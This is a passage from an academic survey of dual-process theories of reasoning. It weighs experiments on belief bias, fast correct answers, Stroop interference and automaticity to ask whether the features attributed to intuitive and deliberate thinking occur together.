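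In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People who answer that the ball costs ten cents have replaced the problem with an easier one, which takes little effort. Working out the correct answer, five cents, takes algebra and more effort. Dewey does not equate low effort with error, since some easy rules of thumb are the best available and some laborious calculations do worse.

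Dewey is also clearer than either side in 2018 about why correlation matters. She points out that a theorist can easily produce an arbitrary dichotomy by calling every process below some level of control Type 1 and every process above it Type 2. Even a natural dividing line deserves a place in psychology only if the processes on either side differ in other interesting ways. These differences may be matters of degree and need not be part of the definition. Her position combines the defenders' point that one feature can define the types with Melnikoff and Bargh's point that a feature unrelated to any other would not be worth using. Dewey thinks a difference in cost would probably not be enough by itself, and she puts the burden of finding others on dual-process theorists.

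Dewey's proposal could fail in two ways. Analytic engagement might be gradual, with no point that separates the processes before it from those after it. Or it might be sudden, but with too little difference between the algorithms on either side. De Neys (2021), in *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models Debate*, replied that whether engagement is sudden or gradual will probably be as intractable as the old question. Dewey had already suspected that behavioural experiments might not be enough and that the answer might have to come from neuroscience.

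Neuroscientists have not so far found a clean division between the two types in the brain. Some researchers associate Type 1 with the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is active during routine behaviour, and Type 2 with the networks for executive control. But parts of the default mode network also take part in goal-based reasoning, which is classed as Type 2. Most dual-process theorists, however, distinguish the types by what the processes do rather than by particular brain mechanisms.

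Philosophers of cognitive science have asked what justifies counting exactly two jobs. The same brain activity might be divided into one job, two or a dozen, depending on what a researcher wants to explain. A theorist could treat the types as useful fictions, as Kahneman did with his two systems, but then she could not cite them as the cause of anyone's mistakes. She could instead define the types separately for each task, using one measure for the selection task, say, and another for the bat-and-ball problem. She would then have to show that "Type 2" refers to the same kind of process in both tasks, which would require features that go together across tasks.

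In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* (2023), De Neys now questions a different assumption, that only deliberation can produce certain answers. Researchers can investigate this without deciding how many types of process there are. He still describes intuition as fast and effortless and deliberation as slower and effortful. In a commentary on that article, Sherman and Klein (2023) objected that researchers need experiments to determine how far any process has the features of one system or the other.

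## Evidence on whether the features go together

Whether the features tend to occur together depends on which mental processes a psychologist counts. Suppose she examines 100 judgements about other people and finds that consciousness, intentionality, efficiency and controllability each occur in half of them, independently of one another. The correlation between any two features is zero, and about 88 of the judgements are hybrids, with a mix of Type 1 and Type 2 features. If she then adds 50 reflexes that have every Type 1 feature and 50 long divisions that have every Type 2 feature, the correlation between any two features rises to 0.5.

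Psychologists have no agreed list of mental processes from which to draw a sample for testing whether the features go together. Melnikoff and Bargh call the features completely uncorrelated, while Evans and Stanovich expect a strong correlation among some of them. Neither pair says which processes their claim covers.

Most experiments that bear on the dispute are much narrower than a survey. The experimenter gives people one task, limits their time or attention, and sees how their answers change.

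### Belief bias

Psychologists call it belief bias when people accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. One such argument is that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises could both be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

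Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, placed arguments like this one inside prose passages of about 80 words. In their first experiment, 24 students judged four arguments each, one of each kind in the table below. The researchers told them to treat the passage as true and to say yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

| Share of students who accepted the conclusion | Believable | Unbelievable |
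|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Validity made a large difference when the conclusion was unbelievable but none when it was believable. Students answered correctly 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% of the time when they conflicted.

The usual dual-process explanation is that people get a quick Type 1 answer from their beliefs and need Type 2 thinking to check the logic. If so, people with less time or less free working memory should rely more on belief. Evans and Curtis-Holmes tested the first prediction in 2005 by requiring an answer within ten seconds, which substantially increased belief bias and reduced the number of correct answers. De Neys tested the second in 2006 by giving people a demanding memory task while they reasoned, and this also increased the bias.

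These results connect logical answers with time and working memory, so they support part of the traditional list. But the experimenters varied only one of Melnikoff and Bargh's four features, efficiency. Neither experiment shows that the quick answers were also the effortless ones, because one limited time and the other limited memory.

The original experiment gives some hints about the other three features. The students relied on belief against their instructions, which suggests that this was unintended and hard to suppress. But a student who could not tell whether a conclusion followed may have decided to go by what she knew, which would make her reliance on belief intentional. Evans and colleagues also asked the students to explain their answers. They judged that some explanations rationalised a prejudiced decision and that others showed real reasoning from the premises. Even the students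 who reasoned from the premises showed a little belief bias, which fits the idea that belief can influence people without their knowing it. But an explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of what a student was aware of at the time.

If resisting belief bias takes working memory, people with more working memory should resist it better. Robison and Unsworth (2016) examined this in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. The 157 participants in their first experiment showed the usual bias, responding more slowly and less accurately when validity and believability conflicted. But De Neys (2023) lists the study in his review among those with negative or null results for the traditional view.

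That review also cites estimates of how much time and attention matter. In one of the largest studies of reasoning biases, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that limiting people's time or attention lowered their accuracy from 62% to 52% on average. Some theorists think people are generous by intuition and selfish on reflection, and a 2019 meta-analysis by Rand found that limiting deliberation raised generous choices by about 3%. Both effects are in the direction that dual-process theorists predicted. But if correct answers depended on deliberation, accuracy should have fallen by much more than ten points, even if some of the remaining correct answers were lucky guesses.

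### Correct answers that come first

Experimenters who impose a deadline learn what people answer when hurried, but not what the same people would have answered with more time. They can learn both by asking for two answers to each problem. Participants first give whatever comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like. In 2017, Bago and De Neys imposed both a deadline and a memory load on the first answer to minimize deliberation.

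On the traditional account, people who reach the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem, five cents, first think of ten cents and then correct it. But many people answered five cents from the start.

In one experiment published in 2023, 159 people worked on bat-and-ball problems, syllogisms and problems that set a stereotype against a statistic. They had three to five seconds to give a first answer while remembering the positions of four crosses in a grid. On problems where the tempting answer was wrong, 35% of first answers were right, compared with 41% of answers after reflection, so people did not correct most of their errors. When the final answer was right, the first answer had also been right in 79% of cases.

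The same experimenters applied the method to the Stroop task. Participants had 750 milliseconds to give a first report of the ink colour while holding six digits in memory. When word and ink conflicted, they still pressed the right one of four keys 67% of the time. When their final response was right, their first had been right in 71% of cases. The corresponding figure was 69% in a similar task, where participants reported which way an arrow pointed while the arrows around it pointed the other way.

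The deadlines were so tight that the experimenters discarded more than 40% of the trials in these two experiments, mostly because participants had responded too late. If the discarded trials were mainly ones that needed correction, the percentages are too high. The experimenters therefore repeated the analysis, counting every missed deadline as a wrong first response. The percentages fell to 47% for the Stroop task and 43% for the arrows, still far more than the traditional account allows.

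The Stroop result bears on whether Melnikoff and Bargh's features go together. Reading is a standard example of an automatic process, and psychologists have usually assumed that overriding it takes effort. These participants overrode it in a little over half a second while their memory was occupied. The process was intentional, since they were following instructions, and controlled, since they kept the word from determining their response. It also seems to have been fairly efficient, which would make it a hybrid of the two types. It was not unconscious, though, because the words were plainly visible.

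The experiments do not separate speed from efficiency, because participants always faced the deadline and the memory load together. They do show that correct answers can be fast and fairly effortless. Evans and Stanovich can accept this, because they treat correctness as only a typical correlate of Type 2 thinking. It is a bigger problem for researchers who use speed to tell the types apart. Thompson (2018) makes this point about evidence that people can judge quickly by logic or probability as well as by belief. Many dual-process explanations rely on speed, and they are much weaker if both kinds of reasoning can be fast.

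The 2023 experimenters also checked whether people behaved consistently across tasks. Those who often corrected a wrong first response in the Stroop task were slightly more likely to do so on the reasoning problems, with a correlation of 0.18. For responses that were right from the start, the correlation was 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance. If both tasks drew on a single general ability to deliberate, one would expect a stronger link, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

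### Dropping the link between types and answers

De Neys concludes from such findings that theorists should give up what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that intuition cannot produce some answers. He accepts that deliberation sometimes leads people to replace a wrong first answer with a right one, but he thinks this is the exception.

A sceptic could reply that participants managed a little deliberation before the deadline. De Neys accepts that no experiment can exclude this, because dual-process theory does not specify how short a deadline or how heavy a load is enough to prevent deliberation. This also limits the evidence for his own view, which requires the first answers to be intuitive.

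De Neys therefore adds an argument that does not depend on a deadline. Many dual-process theorists hold that people begin with intuition and start to deliberate when they notice that their intuitive answer conflicts with a better one. But if only deliberation can produce the better answer, they must already have deliberated to notice the conflict. De Neys avoids this circularity by proposing that intuition can produce both answers. His proposal fits the finding that people who give the tempting wrong answer are often slower and less confident than they are on similar problems without a conflict, even under time pressure or cognitive load. Some studies have failed to find this effect.

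De Neys still assumes that each process is either intuitive or deliberate. Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior*, reject this assumption, though they agree with him that neither type of process has answers exclusive to it. Besides practised driving, they cite the inhibition of racial bias as a mixed case. Old age and alcohol weaken this inhibition, which suggests that it needs mental resources, yet it often works well on implicit tests of bias, which suggests that it is automatic. They write that the four features "rarely all coincide", but the features could still be correlated.

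Sherman and his colleagues trace the problem to a confusion between what a process does and the conditions under which it can run. "Suppressing a response" describes what a process does. Whether a person can do this without attention, or without meaning to, needs a separate test. In their own research, they use a mathematical model to estimate several processes from the pattern of people's responses, and then see how each estimate changes when conditions change.

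Even this method can lead researchers to infer one feature from another, which it is meant to prevent. Sherman and Klein call two of the processes in their model relatively inefficient because short deadlines impair them. Because a deadline limits time and efficiency concerns attention, they have to assume that slow processes also demand more attention, and so that two of the features go together.

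### When one feature makes up for another

In a later review, also called *Automaticity*, Moors (2016) drew on research on perception to ask whether goals, attention and consciousness are necessary or sufficient for one another. These three correspond roughly to control, efficiency and awareness.

She found no pair that always went together. When people direct attention to the place where an image will flash too briefly for them to see, they process the image better but remain unaware of it. In experiments by van Gaal and colleagues, a signal to stop made people stop or slow down even though they did not consciously see it. Ric and Muller showed people an instruction to add, followed by two numbers, all masked so that they would not notice them. The participants then classified a number faster if it was the sum of the two.

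Moors proposes that attention, time, goals and the strength of a stimulus all improve the quality of its mental representation. Modest quality is enough for unconscious processing, but conscious processing needs more. More of one factor can therefore make up for a shortage of another. In one experiment, an unattended image needed 50% more contrast to match an attended one. In another, words that people had seen before were less affected by a lack of attention than new words were. On this account, a process can have little time but plenty of attention, which should not happen if all the features always occur together.

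Moors uses this evidence to argue against perfect alignment, and it is strong evidence for that conclusion. It also counts against Melnikoff and Bargh's claim that the features are completely uncorrelated. Moors found that goals influence attention and that attention influences consciousness. For example, when a second task takes up people's attention, a stimulus has to be stronger for them to notice it. Other things being equal, then, processes that receive a lot of attention should be conscious more often than those that receive little. A strong or familiar stimulus can compensate for a lack of attention and still reach consciousness, which weakens the correlation, so its size will vary with the situation.

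Moors also complicates the invented survey by treating the features as conditions under which a process occurs rather than as fixed properties of the process. The same process might run consciously on one occasion and unconsciously on another, so the psychologist would have to sample occasions as well as processes.

Some of the best-known hybrids, including the one that Keren and Schul used against two-system theories, depend on goals that people pursue without knowing it. The replication record for research on such goals is mixed. In 2001, Bargh and his colleagues reported that people who came across words about achievement in one puzzle did better on the next. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues reported two failed attempts to reproduce this effect. In 2016, Evan Weingarten and colleagues pooled many experiments in which people saw words incidentally, and found a fairly small average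 effect on behaviour. Such an effect is still not enough to show the flexible behaviour that Keren and Schul's example requires. The stop-signal experiments are less open to these doubts, because the participants already know what the signal means and are unaware only that it has appeared. Skilled typing and driving are also hybrids, so the case against perfect alignment does not depend on unconscious goals.

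### Several features on one task

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, measured several features on a single task. Their 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. The researchers told about half the participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the rest to decide consciously and take their time. Those told to take their time spent 9.2 seconds per choice on average, compared with 5.6 for the others, and chose slightly better.

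The two groups did not seem to decide by different methods. Forst and Glöckner compared how well several formal models fitted participants' choices, decision times and confidence. In one family of models, the experts' predictions and the two stocks form a network whose parts strengthen or weaken one another until one stock wins. In the others, the person follows a rule step by step, for example by adding up the predictions and giving more weight to the better experts. A network model fitted best for 59% of participants, and the mix of best-fitting models did not differ reliably between the groups. People also took longer when the evidence did not clearly favour one stock, although the number of predictions was always the same. The network model predicts this, but a model that simply adds up the predictions does not.

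Forst and Glöckner caution that other models might fit as well, and that tasks with several steps might reveal a real difference. Their result also bears more on the number of mechanisms than on whether the features go together. A single mechanism could run slowly, consciously and with effort at some times and have none of these features at others. The features would then be strongly correlated even though there was only one mechanism.

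The participants' descriptions of their own strategies are more relevant to alignment. Each person set ten sliders, each on a 200-point scale between two opposite features. The table shows how much closer the average rating was to the Type 2 end in the group asked to deliberate.

| Type 2 end of the slider | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Controlled | 22 |
| High effort | 19 |
| Conscious | 18 |
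| Slow | 16 |
| Sequential | 12 |
| Logical | 5 |
| Analytic | 5 |
| Rule-based | 1 |
| Abstract | −3 |
| Linked to language | −9 |

Forst and Glöckner take the pattern as a sign that the features commonly assigned to the two types need not occur together. That seems right for the lower half of the table, since people who deliberated did not describe their thinking as noticeably more rule-based or abstract. But control, effort and consciousness, three of Melnikoff and Bargh's four features, all moved in the same direction by similar amounts. None of the differences passes the strict threshold that Forst and Glöckner set to allow for their 28 exploratory tests. The instructions also asked one group to be conscious and take its time, so some participants may have repeated what they were told.

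Group averages also do not show whether the people who found their decisions more conscious were the same people who found them more effortful. The data are public, so someone could check this. But the result would be a correlation across people doing one task, and the dispute is about a correlation across many kinds of mental process.
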